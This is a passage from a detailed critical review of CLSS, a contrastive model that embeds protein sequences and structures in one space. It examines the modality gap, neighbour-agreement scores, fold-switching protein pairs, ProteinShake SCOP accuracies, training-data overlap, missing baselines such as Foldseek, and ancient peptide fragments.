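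Suppose the sequences of three domains, A, B and C, lie on a line at 0, 1 and 3, and their structures lie at the same positions on a parallel line 5 units away. Every sequence is then closer to the other sequences than to any structure, so t-SNE would tend to draw two clouds. But the structure nearest to A's sequence is A's own (at a distance of 5), followed by B's (5.1) and C's (5.8). The sequences rank in the same order by distance from A's sequence, and the two rankings also match for B and C. Searching for structures with a sequence would therefore give the right answers despite the gap.

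### The modality gap

Gaps like this are common in models that join two kinds of data. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) named this the modality gap in *Mind the Gap*. They found that CLIP puts all images in one region of its space and all captions in another, with the centres of the two groups 0.82 apart on a sphere of radius 1. CLIP still matches images with captions very well. Liang and colleagues saw the same separation in models for video, medical images and amino acid sequences.

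Liang and colleagues traced the gap to two causes. The first is random initialization, before any training. A network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and different random weights give a different cone, so the two towers of a contrastive model start apart. The second is training at a low temperature. CLIP ends its training at a temperature of 0.01, and when they shifted its image and text embeddings towards each other, the contrastive loss went up. Even a model they initialized with almost no gap (0.04) had a gap of 0.75 after training at that temperature.

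This effect disappears at higher temperatures. Liang and colleagues retrained CLIP at six temperatures from 0.01 to 1, and the gap shrank a lot or closed at 0.1 and 1. Yanai and colleagues tried no temperature below 0.25 for CLSS, so their training favoured overlapping clouds at every setting. If ProTrek's developers used a low temperature, as CLIP's did, one would expect its clouds to be separate even if it matches sequences and structures well.

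Later researchers have disputed the causes. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that the gap persisted in an idealised experiment without the causes others had proposed. It concludes that the gap comes from contrastive training itself and has little to do with differences between the kinds of data. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including insufficient training and pairs in which one item contains more information than the other.

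The gap does little harm in many uses. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) notes that image and text embeddings can still be compared by cosine similarity (the dot product of vectors of length 1) although they occupy distinct regions. Liang and colleagues raised CLIP's accuracy on one set of small photographs from 90.1% to 90.8% by widening the gap. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* cites two studies in which narrowing it after training could make performance worse. ProTrek's separate clouds are therefore weak evidence against the model, and the case against it depends on what Yanai and colleagues measured in the full space.

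### Counting shared neighbours

For that, they used neighbourhood agreement, in two forms called SeqAgree and StrAgree. SeqAgree starts from the sequence embedding of one domain, the query. A program finds the *k* domains whose sequence embeddings are closest to it, and then the *k* domains whose structure embeddings are closest to that same point. SeqAgree is the number of domains on both lists:

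SeqAgree(*q*) = | kNN<sub>seq</sub>(*s*<sub>*q*</sub>) ∩ kNN<sub>str</sub>(*s*<sub>*q*</sub>) |,

where *s*<sub>*q*</sub> is the sequence embedding of the query *q*. StrAgree is the same count with the query's structure embedding as the starting point. Dividing by *k* turns either count into a percentage.

With myoglobin as the query and *k* = 5, the lists might look like this (the neighbours are invented):

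| List | Five nearest to myoglobin's sequence embedding |
|---|---|
| Sequences | myoglobin, haemoglobin α, haemoglobin β, cytoglobin, neuroglobin |
| Structures | myoglobin, haemoglobin β, cytoglobin, leghaemoglobin, phycocyanin |

Myoglobin, haemoglobin β and cytoglobin are on both lists, so SeqAgree is 3, or 60%.

One of the three shared neighbours is myoglobin itself. The printed formula doesn't exclude the query, which is always at the top of its own sequence list, so a model gets a fifth of the maximum score here just for finding the query's own structure. Contrastive training teaches a model to do this. The bonus shrinks as the neighbourhood grows, falling to 1% at *k* = 100.

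In another respect the measure is harsh, because it gives no credit for near misses. If neuroglobin's structure came sixth, just behind phycocyanin, it would not count. The ECOD set has about 290 domains per X-group on average, so two lists of ten could share no domains and still consist entirely of the query's relatives.

Yanai and colleagues applied the measures to the two versions of CLSS and to ProTrek. The percentages vary with the dataset and with *k*:

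| Model | SeqAgree and StrAgree |
|---|---|
| ProTrek | 31–42% |
| CLSS-sub | 35–71% |
| CLSS-full | 65–89% |

CLSS-full's worst result is well above ProTrek's best, so it scores higher whatever the dataset and neighbourhood size. CLSS-sub's lead is less secure because its range, 35 to 71%, starts inside ProTrek's. The overlapping figures may come from different datasets or values of *k*, in which case CLSS-sub could still be ahead in every like-for-like comparison. But its range runs from roughly ProTrek's level to CLSS-full's, so anyone planning to use it for whole domains would need to check which end applies to their case. CLSS-sub scores lower than CLSS-full because it was trained on fragments.

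Even ProTrek's scores are far above chance. Two random lists of ten from the ECOD set would share 0.03% of their entries, so a score of 31% would be about a thousand times the chance level. The figure at *k* = 100 is harder to interpret, because a model that identified the query's X-group but ordered its members randomly would score about 34% if all the groups were the same size.

Yanai and colleagues also report that, in both versions of CLSS, the distances between pairs of domains have virtually the same distribution for sequences as for structures. This is weaker evidence than the neighbour counts, because two maps can have the same mix of short and long distances and still differ in which domains are close.

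The counts might also look different in a larger collection. The measures are adapted from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which argued that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on the same representation of the world. As evidence, it showed on 1,024 captioned images that the more capable a language model is, the more its neighbours for each item overlap with a vision model's. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the test with a million and found the trend much weaker. The largest set on which Yanai and colleagues report agreement between neighbourhoods has 50,000 domains, while their online viewer has 1.81 million, so each domain there has many more candidates for its list of neighbours.

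### Does ProTrek organise the two kinds of data differently?

Yanai and colleagues conclude from the neighbour counts that ProTrek fails to bring sequences and structures together. This is a fair conclusion about searching, because looking for structures with a ProTrek sequence embedding gives a rather different list from looking for sequences with it. But the counts don't establish the stronger claim that ProTrek's sequences and structures have different internal arrangements, because a modality gap can lower SeqAgree by itself.

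The three domains on a line, whose sequences were at 0, 1 and 3, show how. If the structures are on the same line, 5 units further along, they are at 5, 6 and 8. They are still spaced exactly as the sequences are, but the structure nearest to C's sequence is now A's, at a distance of 2, and C's own structure is the farthest away, at 5. With *k* = 1, SeqAgree for C drops from 100% to 0. A gap is harmless only if it is at right angles to the differences between proteins, as when the structures were directly above the sequences.

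The original measure does not have this weakness. Huh and colleagues compared an image's neighbours among images with its caption's neighbours among captions, so they never measured a distance between the two clouds. By that method, the three domains agree perfectly wherever the second line is. Yanai and colleagues measured both lists of neighbours from the same point. Their version suits CLSS, since the question is whether sequences and structures share one space, but it does not separate two possible faults. The sequences and structures may be arranged differently, or one set may be displaced from the other.

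An easy test could separate them. Liang and colleagues closed CLIP's gap by computing the average difference between the two clouds and shifting every embedding accordingly. If the same shift brought ProTrek's agreement close to CLSS-full's, most of ProTrek's deficit would come from the position of its clouds. The article doesn't describe such a test. The ambiguity hardly matters for CLSS-full, because its clouds overlap and its counts are high.

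Huh and colleagues' method would also show how much of the agreement comes from CLSS's training. Because it needs no shared space, it could compare ESM2's sequence embeddings with ESM3's structure embeddings from before the two were trained together, when they may already have agreed quite well. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that vision and language models never trained together could agree more closely than models built to align images with text. It also reports that a network's depth and width can distort measures of similarity. This is a reason for caution here because CLSS's embeddings have 32 numbers, far fewer than ProTrek's.

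### Similar sequences, different shapes

The hardest domains for CLSS are those whose sequences belong close together but whose structures belong far apart. Working with domains rather than whole proteins does not avoid this conflict. In *Sequence-similar, structure-dissimilar protein pairs in the PDB*, Kosloff and Kolodny (2008) looked at pairs of protein chains with similar sequences but very different structures. In 60% to 80% of the pairs, the difference was inside a domain rather than in the angle between two domains that each kept their shape.

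The conflict is greatest when two proteins have identical sequences but different structures. The sequence tower then computes one embedding for both proteins, while the structure tower can compute a different one for each. If the structure embeddings are 60 degrees apart on the sphere, the best position for the sequence embedding is halfway between them, 30 degrees from each, where its dot product with each is 0.87 instead of 1. Training can also change the structure adapter to bring the two structure embeddings closer together, but then the model loses part of the difference between the structures. If the sequences differ by even one residue, the sequence tower could also learn which residues determine the shape and separate the sequence embeddings, but this would be hard for a small network that averages over all the residues.

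Yanai and colleagues tested this on Røgen's set, whose members they call metamorphic. The term usually refers more narrowly to a single protein that switches between two folds, such as the RfaH domain that changes from helices to strands. In *Iterative Modeling via Structural Diffusion*, Luzik and Skrynnikov used AI to model the whole path between folds for this domain and two other metamorphic proteins, GA98 and SA1 V90T.

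Røgen (2024), in *Sequence‐Similar Protein Domain Pairs With Structural or Topological Dissimilarity*, compared 966,546 pairs of CATH domains in which at least 30% of the residues match. For each pair, a program moved one chain in a straight line onto the other and checked whether the chain had to pass through itself. If it did, the program looked for a small detour, rearranging at most 15 segments of the chain at a time. In 4,386 pairs, no such detour avoided the self-crossing for at least one alignment of the chains, so Røgen classes their topologies as different.

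Such a pair can look almost the same. In one of Røgen's examples, two structures from the Protein Data Bank (4qlf and 1ra9) share 99% of their residues, and their matched atoms are typically about 2.5 ångströms apart, less than the distance between neighbouring residues in a chain. But one chain goes through an open loop and the other goes around it. This difference matters for how the protein folds but affects few residues, so it may barely change an average over the whole domain. CLSS could then give both structures nearly the same embedding without conflict.

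Large differences in shape are rarer. When Røgen matched the chains by sequence, the typical distance between matched atoms exceeded 6 ångströms in only 1.27% of the pairs. Some of these differences are simple movements. In a glutamate transporter, for example, two parts rotate almost rigidly as it opens to the other side of the membrane. Others suit this test better. One domain of the SARS coronavirus's main protease has two quite different forms with the same sequence, one as part of the normal protein and one in which two copies exchange a helix. Røgen also checked for 98 known fold-switching pairs, but only three were among the domains in the study, and none of the three met the criterion for different topologies.

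Røgen published a list of more than 25,000 pairs that differ substantially in shape or are hard to move onto each other, and the 9,899 domains presumably come from it. A few of the differences may not be real. Two of the structures Røgen discusses come from a retracted paper but are still in CATH. Røgen also found that topologies differ most often between a structure from X-ray crystallography and one from nuclear magnetic resonance, so the experimental method or conditions may cause some of the variation.

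On this set, Yanai and colleagues found that CLSS's sequence and structure maps were generally similar, and that both grouped domains by architecture. The groups were far less distinct in the other models' maps. When the researchers combined the set with the ordinary CATH domains, the set's members were spread over different regions instead of forming their own cluster.

The grouping by architecture is a weaker result than it seems. Røgen looked for pairs within CATH's sequence families, and all members of a family have the same class, architecture and fold. (Røgen's "topology" is the route of the chain, whereas CATH's topology level is the fold.) A model that ignored every difference between the two domains of a pair would therefore still group them correctly by architecture. The spread over the combined map is also unsurprising, since the pairs come from many different folds.

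The similarity of the two maps is more informative, because it shows that these domains don't break the agreement between sequence and structure. But it doesn't show how CLSS achieves that agreement. If the two sequences of a pair are close together and the maps match, the two structures must also be close together, which means the model has discarded at least some of the difference in shape. The researchers plotted the distance between sequence and structure for each of Røgen's pairs, but the main text gives no numbers. The distance between the two structures of each pair would be more useful, especially for pairs with identical sequences and very different shapes. Until someone publishes those distances, researchers who study fold switching shouldn't rely on CLSS to tell the two forms of a protein apart.

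### Home advantage

CLSS was trained on ECOD domains, and the tests also used domains. ProTrek was trained on whole proteins, so a domain cut from a longer chain is less like its training data. A comparison on whole proteins would put CLSS at a disadvantage instead, but the article doesn't include one.

Many of the test domains were probably also in CLSS's training data. The training set was a random sample of more than half of ECOD's collection, and the article doesn't mention removing training domains from the ECOD test set. For domains in both sets, CLSS had already been trained to place the same sequence near the same structure. Testing on CATH only partly addresses this overlap. Different curators set its domain boundaries, so the results show that CLSS tolerates different boundaries, but CATH and ECOD both draw on the Protein Data Bank and share many proteins.

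The results on the validation domains are only partly reassuring, because the researchers used those domains to choose the model's settings and many have relatives in the training set. A stricter test would remove entire X-groups from the training data and check whether each removed domain's sequence and structure still land in the same place. Retraining CLSS for this would take a modest amount of compute. A fair comparison with ProTrek would also require giving ProTrek some training on domains first.

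## Does it agree with expert classifications and beat other models?

A model can place a domain's sequence and structure together but still put them among the wrong neighbours, so Yanai and colleagues compared distances in CLSS's space with expert classifications and tested how well a protein's neighbours predict its SCOP label. CLSS-full did well in both comparisons. Given structures, it beat every other model in the table, but given sequences, it was only about level with ProstT5 on two of the three versions of the test. CLSS's training data probably included many of the test proteins, and the table omits the search tools that biologists would otherwise use.

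### Distances between relatives

Yanai and colleagues measured the distance between pairs of domains in the full 32 dimensions and sorted the pairs by the closest ECOD level that both domains share. One set contained pairs from the same H-group, another contained pairs that share only an X-group, and so on down to pairs from different structural classes. The 31,696 domains in the ECOD dataset make about 502 million possible pairs. For each set of pairs, the researchers drew a smooth curve of how the distances were distributed, using kernel density estimation, which replaces each distance with a small bell curve and adds the curves up.

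If the map matches the experts' judgement, the curve should move towards longer distances as the shared group becomes broader. It does so for both versions of CLSS, with sequences and with structures, and for CATH's levels too. Pairs from the same H-group are the closest.

Yanai and colleagues call this agreement striking because CLSS learned without labels. It is a success, but not a great surprise, because ECOD's curators group domains by similarity of sequence and shape, and CLSS's training favours whatever features connect the two. The result suggests that CLSS learned many of the same features that the curators use.

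Large groups dominate the curves because the number of pairs grows with the square of a group's size. An H-group of 3,000 domains contains about 4.5 million pairs, while one of 60 contains 1,770. The article doesn't mention weighting the groups equally, so its curves may barely reflect performance on small families. One would expect CLSS to do worst on those families, because they supplied the least training data.

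### Jensen–Shannon divergence

Two curves can be in the right order and still overlap so much that a distance reveals little about how closely two domains are related. To measure the separation, Yanai and colleagues used Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions *P* and *Q*, with *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2 as their average, the formula is

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log<sub>2</sub>(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log<sub>2</sub>(*Q*/*M*),

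where each sum runs over all possible distances. (For smooth curves, an integral replaces the sum.) The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose between two groups, draws a pair of domains from the chosen group and reveals only the distance between them. Working out how the coin landed takes one bit of information, and the divergence is the average fraction of that bit that the distance supplies. Here are two invented models, with distances sorted into three ranges:

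| | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, same H-group | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Model A, same X-group only | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Model B, same H-group | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Model B, same X-group only | 10% | 60% | 30% |

Both models tend to place closer relatives nearer together. But the divergence is 0.08 for model A and 0.56 for model B, so a distance from model B is about seven times as informative as one from model A.

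This measure works well for comparing models with very different embeddings, because stretching or shrinking all of a model's distances doesn't change it. But it ignores order, so a model that put close relatives far apart and unrelated domains together could also score highly. The divergence therefore means little without the curves.

By this measure, CLSS-full separated the levels better than any other model compared, for both sequences and structures. The main text gives the ranking but not the size of the lead. The ECOD comparison also favours CLSS somewhat, because it was trained on ECOD's domains.

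### A reference without curators

The third reference was a computed score, so it doesn't depend on where curators draw the line between groups. TM-align is a program that superimposes two protein structures and matches up their residues. Its score is

TM = (1/*L*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> 1 / (1 + (*d*<sub>*i*</sub>/*d*<sub>0</sub>)²),

where *L* is the length of the reference protein, *d*<sub>*i*</sub> is the distance between the two residues in matched pair *i*, and *d*<sub>0</sub> is a scale that grows with *L*. For a protein of 100 residues, *d*<sub>0</sub> is about 3.7 ångströms, so a pair of residues that far apart counts for half as much as a perfect match. Identical structures score 1, and a score above 0.5 usually means that two proteins have the same fold.

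The TM-scores came precomputed from ProteinShake, a software package of protein datasets and tests. For *ProteinShake*, Kucera, Oliver and colleagues (2023) picked 1,000 single-chain proteins at random and aligned every pair. ProteinShake's *datasets* page now lists 994 of these proteins, and Yanai and colleagues used 993, which make 492,528 pairs. They grouped the pairs by TM-score and plotted the embedding distances for each group.

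They report that sequences and structures gave virtually identical distributions on this set too. They make the stronger claim, that distances follow the reference, only for ECOD and CATH. The main text doesn't give the rank correlation between embedding distance and TM-score, which would be a natural summary and is ProteinShake's standard measure for predicting structural similarity. Proteins picked at random seldom resemble each other, so relatively few of the 492,528 pairs can show how CLSS treats similar structures.

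### Predicting labels from neighbours

Even well-separated curves don't guarantee that a protein's nearest neighbours are related to it, because unrelated pairs vastly outnumber related ones. *LEMON-ZEST* (2026), which tests another protein language model, reports about 200 unrelated pairs for every related one for folds in SCOP. Suppose that half of all related pairs are closer than a certain distance, but only 2% of unrelated pairs are. Of two related pairs and 400 unrelated ones, on average one related pair and eight unrelated pairs would fall within that distance, so eight in nine of the apparent relatives would be false. A biologist with a new protein will look mainly at its few nearest neighbours, and the ProteinShake test measures how reliable those are.

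The benchmark uses 10,066 single-chain proteins from the Protein Data Bank, divided into training, validation and test sets. Each protein has SCOP labels for family, superfamily, fold and class. Each test protein's label is predicted from the labels of the *k* training proteins with the closest embeddings. Yanai and colleagues chose the *k* that worked best on the validation set and reported accuracy, the fraction of test proteins with a correct prediction. This method doesn't train a classifier on top of the embeddings, so accuracy depends directly on how well each model places proteins with the same label near each other.

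Family is the hardest level to predict. ProteinShake's code lists 3,042 families, an average of 3.3 proteins per family. A prediction can be right only if the training set includes at least one other member of the family.

ProteinShake offers three ways of dividing the data:

- The random split ignores similarity, so a test protein may have a close relative in the training set.
- The sequence split first clusters proteins with similar sequences and keeps each cluster in one set.
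- The structure split does the same for proteins with similar shapes. A program picks a protein at random, uses the search tool Foldseek to find all proteins with a similar structure, and puts the whole group into the test or validation set. It repeats this until the set is large enough.

Kucera and colleagues set the default similarity limit at 70% for both the sequence and structure splits. They measure structural similarity with the local distance difference test, which compares the distances between nearby atoms in one structure with the corresponding distances in the other.

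With sequences as input, Yanai and colleagues found these accuracies:

| Split and level | CLSS-full | CLSS-sub | ESM2 | ESM3 | ProstT5 | ProTrek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure: family | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Structure: superfamily | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Structure: fold | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Structure: class | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
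| Sequence: family | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Sequence: superfamily | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Sequence: fold | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Sequence: class | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Random: family | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Random: superfamily | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Random: fold | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
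| Random: class | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

CLSS-full leads at every level of the structure split. On the sequence split, it ties with ProstT5 on family, superfamily and fold and leads by 0.01 on class. On the random split, ProstT5 leads on family and superfamily and ties on fold and class. Yanai and colleagues call CLSS-full the top performer overall, which is fair by number of wins, but a user with sequences could expect similar accuracy from ProstT5 on the sequence and random splits. CLSS-full's advantage there is its far smaller sequence tower.

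With structures as input, CLSS-full has the highest accuracy on all 12 tests. On family, for example, it scores 0.82, 0.76 and 0.73 on the structure, sequence and random splits, while ProstT5 scores 0.75, 0.72 and 0.69. With sequences as input, CLSS-full's accuracy is at most 0.04 lower, so biologists studying a protein whose structure hasn't been determined can skip the computation needed to predict one.

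CLSS-sub does much worse. With sequence input, it scores below ESM2, the model it started from, on five of the 12 tests, and it comes last of the six models on family labels in the random split. Training on fragments seems to have made it lose much of the detail that distinguishes one family from another, although it still recognises the broad structural class better than ESM2 does.

### What produced the gain?

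CLSS-full beats ESM2 by 0.06 to 0.13 with sequences, and beats ESM3 by 0.04 to 0.12 with structures. Yanai and colleagues attribute both gains to joining sequence and structure in one space.

The gain over ESM3 is more surprising, because CLSS leaves ESM3 unchanged and trains only the adapter after it. The adapter can't add information about a protein, so ESM3's output must already have contained what the nearest-neighbour search needed, mixed with other information that had too much influence on the distances. The adapter presumably suppresses this irrelevant information.

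A trained classifier could do some of the same work by learning which numbers in ESM3's or ESM2's embeddings matter for SCOP labels. *CATHe2*, for example, trains a small neural network to recognise CATH superfamilies from ProstT5's embeddings. The nearest-neighbour test therefore favours models whose training shaped the distances between their embeddings, as contrastive training does. The test is a reasonable way to judge a map, but it doesn't establish that CLSS's embeddings contain more information than ESM3's.

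In the sequence tower, ESM2 was trained contrastively, given information about structure, and adapted to ECOD's domains, all at the same time. A control model trained contrastively on the same domains but without structures, for instance by matching two fragments of one sequence, would show how much of the gain comes from structure. The article's comparisons of training settings don't include such a control.

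### How much do small gaps mean?

The table has no error bars. If ProteinShake's ready-made splits use the same 80:10:10 division as its code for custom tasks, each test set has about 1,007 proteins, so a gap of 0.01 corresponds to about ten proteins and a gap of 0.02 to about 20.

Whether a 20-protein lead matters depends on how often the two models disagree. If exactly one of ProstT5 and CLSS-full were right on 100 of the test proteins, ProstT5's 0.02 lead on family would come from about 60 wins and 40 losses. Tossing a fair coin 100 times gives a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. A 0.01 lead would mean 55 wins and 45 losses, and a split at least that uneven happens by chance more than a third of the time. Rounding adds more doubt, because scores reported as 0.81 and 0.80 can differ by almost nothing or by nearly 0.02. ProstT5's narrow leads on the random split and CLSS-full's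 0.01 lead on the sequence split are therefore weak evidence that either model is better.

The gap of 0.13 between CLSS-full and ESM2 on family labels in the structure split, about 130 proteins, is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the two models never failed on the same protein, which would make chance variation as large as possible, the gap would be six times the standard error. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the sequence and structure splits put whole groups of similar proteins into the test set, and a model that fails on one protein in a group is likely to fail on the others.

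Scores also vary when a model is retrained. The supplement to *ProteinShake* reports results for three kinds of neural network, each trained four times from different random starting points. On the SCOP task, the standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.004 to 0.027. CLSS is a different kind of model, so its scores may vary more or less than these, but the CLSS article gives only one score for each version.

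A precise enough test can show that a small difference is real. *ProtSent* (2026), which describes the compact contrastive model built on ESM2, reports an interval for each comparison. A version with 128 numbers beat a version with 640 by 0.010 on superfamilies, with an interval from 0.007 to 0.014. On families, the difference was −0.002 and the interval included zero. Similar intervals for CLSS would take little computation, since the embeddings already exist and only the list of right and wrong predictions is needed.

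### The structure split was the easiest

Kucera and colleagues designed the structure split to be the hardest of the three, and it was in their experiments. Their best network scored 0.495 on the SCOP task with the random split, 0.503 with the sequence split and 0.415 with the structure split, according to the supplement to *ProteinShake*. *Learning Protein Structure-Function Relationships through Knowledge-guided Representation Decomposition* (2026) notes that scores on ProteinShake are usually highest on the random split, lower on the sequence split and lowest on the structure split.

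In the table for CLSS, the order is reversed. CLSS-full's accuracy on families rises from 0.71 on the random split to 0.75 on the sequence split and 0.82 on the structure split. ESM2, ESM3 and ProstT5 show the same pattern. ProTrek is the only exception. Its accuracy on class with sequence input drops from 0.89 on the random split to 0.84 on the structure split. The main text doesn't mention the reversal.

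The choice of test proteins may explain it. SCOP's folds vary greatly in size. *DeepSF* (2017) counted 1,195 folds in an older version, of which 69% had five or fewer proteins and 5% had more than 50. A random split puts many proteins from tiny families in the test set, and some of these can't be labelled correctly because the training set has no other member of their family. The structure split starts each group from a randomly picked protein, which is more likely to belong to a large group, and then adds the rest of that group. Its test set should therefore contain more proteins from large families, and many of their less similar relatives remain in the training set for a nearest-neighbour search to find. This can't fully explain the result, since the same effect should have helped Kucera and colleagues' networks. The versions of the data may also differ, or the labels of the splits may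 have been mixed up.

CLSS-full's best sequence results, from 0.82 to 0.96, come from the split on which most of the models did best. They are good evidence that it beats the other models on those proteins, but weak evidence that it works well on unfamiliar shapes.

An older test is stricter about keeping relatives of the test proteins out of the training set. *Topotein* (2025) describes this test, which uses 12,312 proteins from SCOP 1.75 for training. Its three test sets contain 1,272 proteins with no restriction on family, 1,254 from families absent from the training set, and 718 from absent superfamilies. On the last set, a model has to recognise a protein's fold from training proteins that the curators don't consider related to it. Results on that set would show whether CLSS still leads when close relatives aren't available.

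### Overlap with the training data

All these splits separate the test proteins from the labelled proteins, but not from the million ECOD domains used to train CLSS. ECOD covers the Protein Data Bank, which is also the source of ProteinShake's proteins, so ECOD and ProteinShake must share many structures.

The overlap is probably large, because CLSS was trained on roughly 58% of ECOD's collection and many proteins have several almost identical entries in the Protein Data Bank. If a protein has five such entries, the chance that at least one was in the training set is about 99%.

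CLSS couldn't have memorised the ECOD and CATH labels, because Yanai and colleagues never used them in training. They argue that their comparisons with these classifications therefore "cannot suffer from data leakage", but training on the structures alone can still improve the results. If a protein from the training set later appears in the test as a sequence, CLSS has already been trained on its structure. The score is then a weaker guide to how well CLSS would handle a newly discovered sequence whose structure is unknown, which is where its sequence tower would be most useful.

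Yanai and colleagues also defend training on everything. They consider it necessary for a map of all proteins, and they note that the developers of ESM3, ProstT5 and ProTrek did the same. Training on everything makes sense for the map, whose purpose is to arrange known proteins. It may also give CLSS no great advantage over those three models, which probably trained on many of the same proteins. But ESM2 trained on sequences alone, so some of the gap between CLSS-full and ESM2 may come from CLSS-full having trained on the test proteins' structures, rather than from a general ability to infer structural relationships from sequence.

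The researchers checked for overlap by using BLAST, a standard program for finding similar sequences, to compare every ProteinShake protein with a database of all training and validation sequences. For each protein, they recorded the best match, the percentage of identical residues and how much of the protein the match covered. According to Yanai and colleagues, the supplementary figure shows the results for the 993 proteins with TM-align scores, while the accuracies in the table come from the larger set of 10,066. Measuring the overlap doesn't remove it, so a simple next step would be to recompute the accuracies using only test proteins without a close match in the training data.

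A more thorough remedy is to remove relatives before training. *Contrastive Representation Learning for 3D Protein Structures* (2022), which Yanai and colleagues cite, did this for the SCOP 1.75 test. For each of the three test sets, the researchers deleted from the training data every annotated chain with the same fold as a test protein, then trained a separate model on the remaining 313,616 to 377,271 chains.

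Domain boundaries are a smaller concern here. ProteinShake's code appears to supply whole chains, with one set of SCOP labels per Protein Data Bank entry, although Yanai and colleagues describe the inputs as domains. If they used uncut chains, the test slightly disadvantages CLSS, which was trained on domains, and its good scores are more impressive. Uncut chains would also introduce some errors for every model, because the label for a two-domain chain would describe only one domain, and a neighbour that resembles the other would count as a mistake.

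### Missing rivals

Foldseek, the tool that Kucera and colleagues used to make the structure split, is the most obvious omission from the table. It turns each structure into a string of letters, much like ProstT5's, and then aligns the strings. It is fast enough to search very large databases, and many biologists would use it to find a protein's structural relatives. Without its score, the table shows that CLSS-full beats other language models at this task, but not that it beats current practice. The comparison would be fairer on the random and sequence splits, because the structure split removes the matches that Foldseek finds most similar.

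The table also omits ordinary sequence search. BLAST, or a more sensitive search using a profile of a whole family, would probably identify many families on the random split, where close relatives remain in the training set. The accuracy of such a search would show how many test proteins can be classified without a language model.

Even among language models, the comparison is narrow. The table includes only the small version of ESM2 from which CLSS's sequence tower started. That is the right baseline for measuring what the training added, but a biologist who wants accuracy would more likely choose a larger version. The table also leaves out S-PLM and newer models such as ESMC. *A tri-modal contrastive learning framework for protein representation learning* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents another close competitor, which aligns structures and text from the scientific literature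 with sequences.

Yanai and colleagues did not compare CLSS with the model from *Endowing Protein Language Models with Structural Knowledge*, which they cite. That paper added structural information to a language model and tested it on ProteinShake's SCOP task, using only the structure split. Running that model through the same nearest-neighbour search would have been especially easy, and would have given a direct comparison with a rival built for the same purpose.

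Other papers use more varied tests. *Traditional machine learning vs. deep learning from dynamic graph representations* (2026) uses 72 datasets that cover all four levels of CATH and SCOPe, an extended version of SCOP. In one dataset, domains share at most 40% sequence identity, and in another, at most 25%. *LEMON-ZEST* repeats its search for proteins with the same fold at six limits on sequence identity, which shows how quickly accuracy falls as the relatives become more distant. ProteinShake's default splits use a single limit of 70%, so they can't measure this decline.

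Methods that keep a separate vector for each residue may be the strongest competitors to CLSS at finding distant relatives. Cohn, Gumaste and colleagues (2026), in *PROTOCOL*, argue that condensing a protein into one vector can hide the short motifs or conserved residues that reveal a distant relationship. Their model compares two proteins residue by residue, and on SCOPe superfamilies it beat both alignment programs and models that use a single vector. CLSS averages over all residues and keeps only 32 numbers, so it should be particularly prone to this problem. But it is faster and more compact, since a residue-by-residue method stores hundreds of vectors for a typical protein.

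## Can it place fragments of proteins?

CLSS-sub, the version of the model trained on fragments, places fragments of 20 to 60 residues roughly where their parent domains lie. Neither CLSS-full nor any other model that Yanai and colleagues tested does this. However, CLSS-sub is worse than CLSS-full at matching whole sequences with structures. The fragments it misplaces come mostly from folds that mix helices and strands, which provide some of the best evidence about the earliest proteins. The tests also don't show whether a fragment's position reflects anything beyond the domain it was cut from.

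### Remnants of the first proteins

Most possible chains of amino acids don't fold, so the first domains are unlikely to have started as random sequences of a hundred residues. Many biologists suspect they grew from shorter peptides by repetition, fusion and gradual extension. A peptide that became part of two different domains may have left a similar segment in each, even if the domains have nothing else in common.

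Alva, Söding and Lupas (2015), in *A vocabulary of ancient peptides at the origin of folded proteins*, looked for such segments in 9,452 domains, no two of which shared more than 30% of their residues. They compared the domains using HHsearch, a program that matches statistical profiles of protein families instead of single sequences, and then checked whether the matching segments also had similar shapes. They excluded domains that resembled each other as a whole, which left 40 fragments of 9 to 38 residues (median 24). Each fragment occurs in at least two folds, and together they cover 130 of the 1,194 folds in SCOPe. Thirteen of them touch DNA or RNA, compared with two in a reference set of 40 common structural motifs. Alva and colleagues take this as a sign that the original peptides assisted RNA molecules before proteins could fold on their own.

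Two of the researchers behind CLSS, Kolodny and Ben-Tal, contributed to a larger collection, described in *Bridging Themes* (Kolodny, Nepomnyachiy and colleagues, 2021). The team searched ECOD for similar segments in domains from different X-groups, which the curators regard as separate lineages. They started from about 12,700 "themes", segments already known to recur in proteins, and looked for matches whose neighbouring sequences were dissimilar. They found 525 of these bridging themes in 73 X-groups, averaging 49 residues in length and 30% sequence identity. One theme connects an enzyme, succinate dehydrogenase, with part of an RNA polymerase. The two versions match at 34% of 47 positions and both hold a cluster of iron and sulfur atoms, but they fold quite differently.

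Other searches also found many shared segments. Fuzzle, a database at the University of Bayreuth, lists 1,337 fragments that occur across 519 folds. *Evidence for the emergence of β-trefoils by 'Peptide Budding' from an IgG-like β-sandwich* reports that the β-trefoils, a single X-group, share segments with 68 other X-groups, about 3% of the lineages in ECOD.

The details depend heavily on the search method. Alva and colleagues' collection and Kolodny and colleagues' share only 17 X-groups and only three pairs of linked X-groups. Kolodny and colleagues attribute this to different rules, such as their own minimum length of 20 residues. Both collections are therefore probably far from complete.

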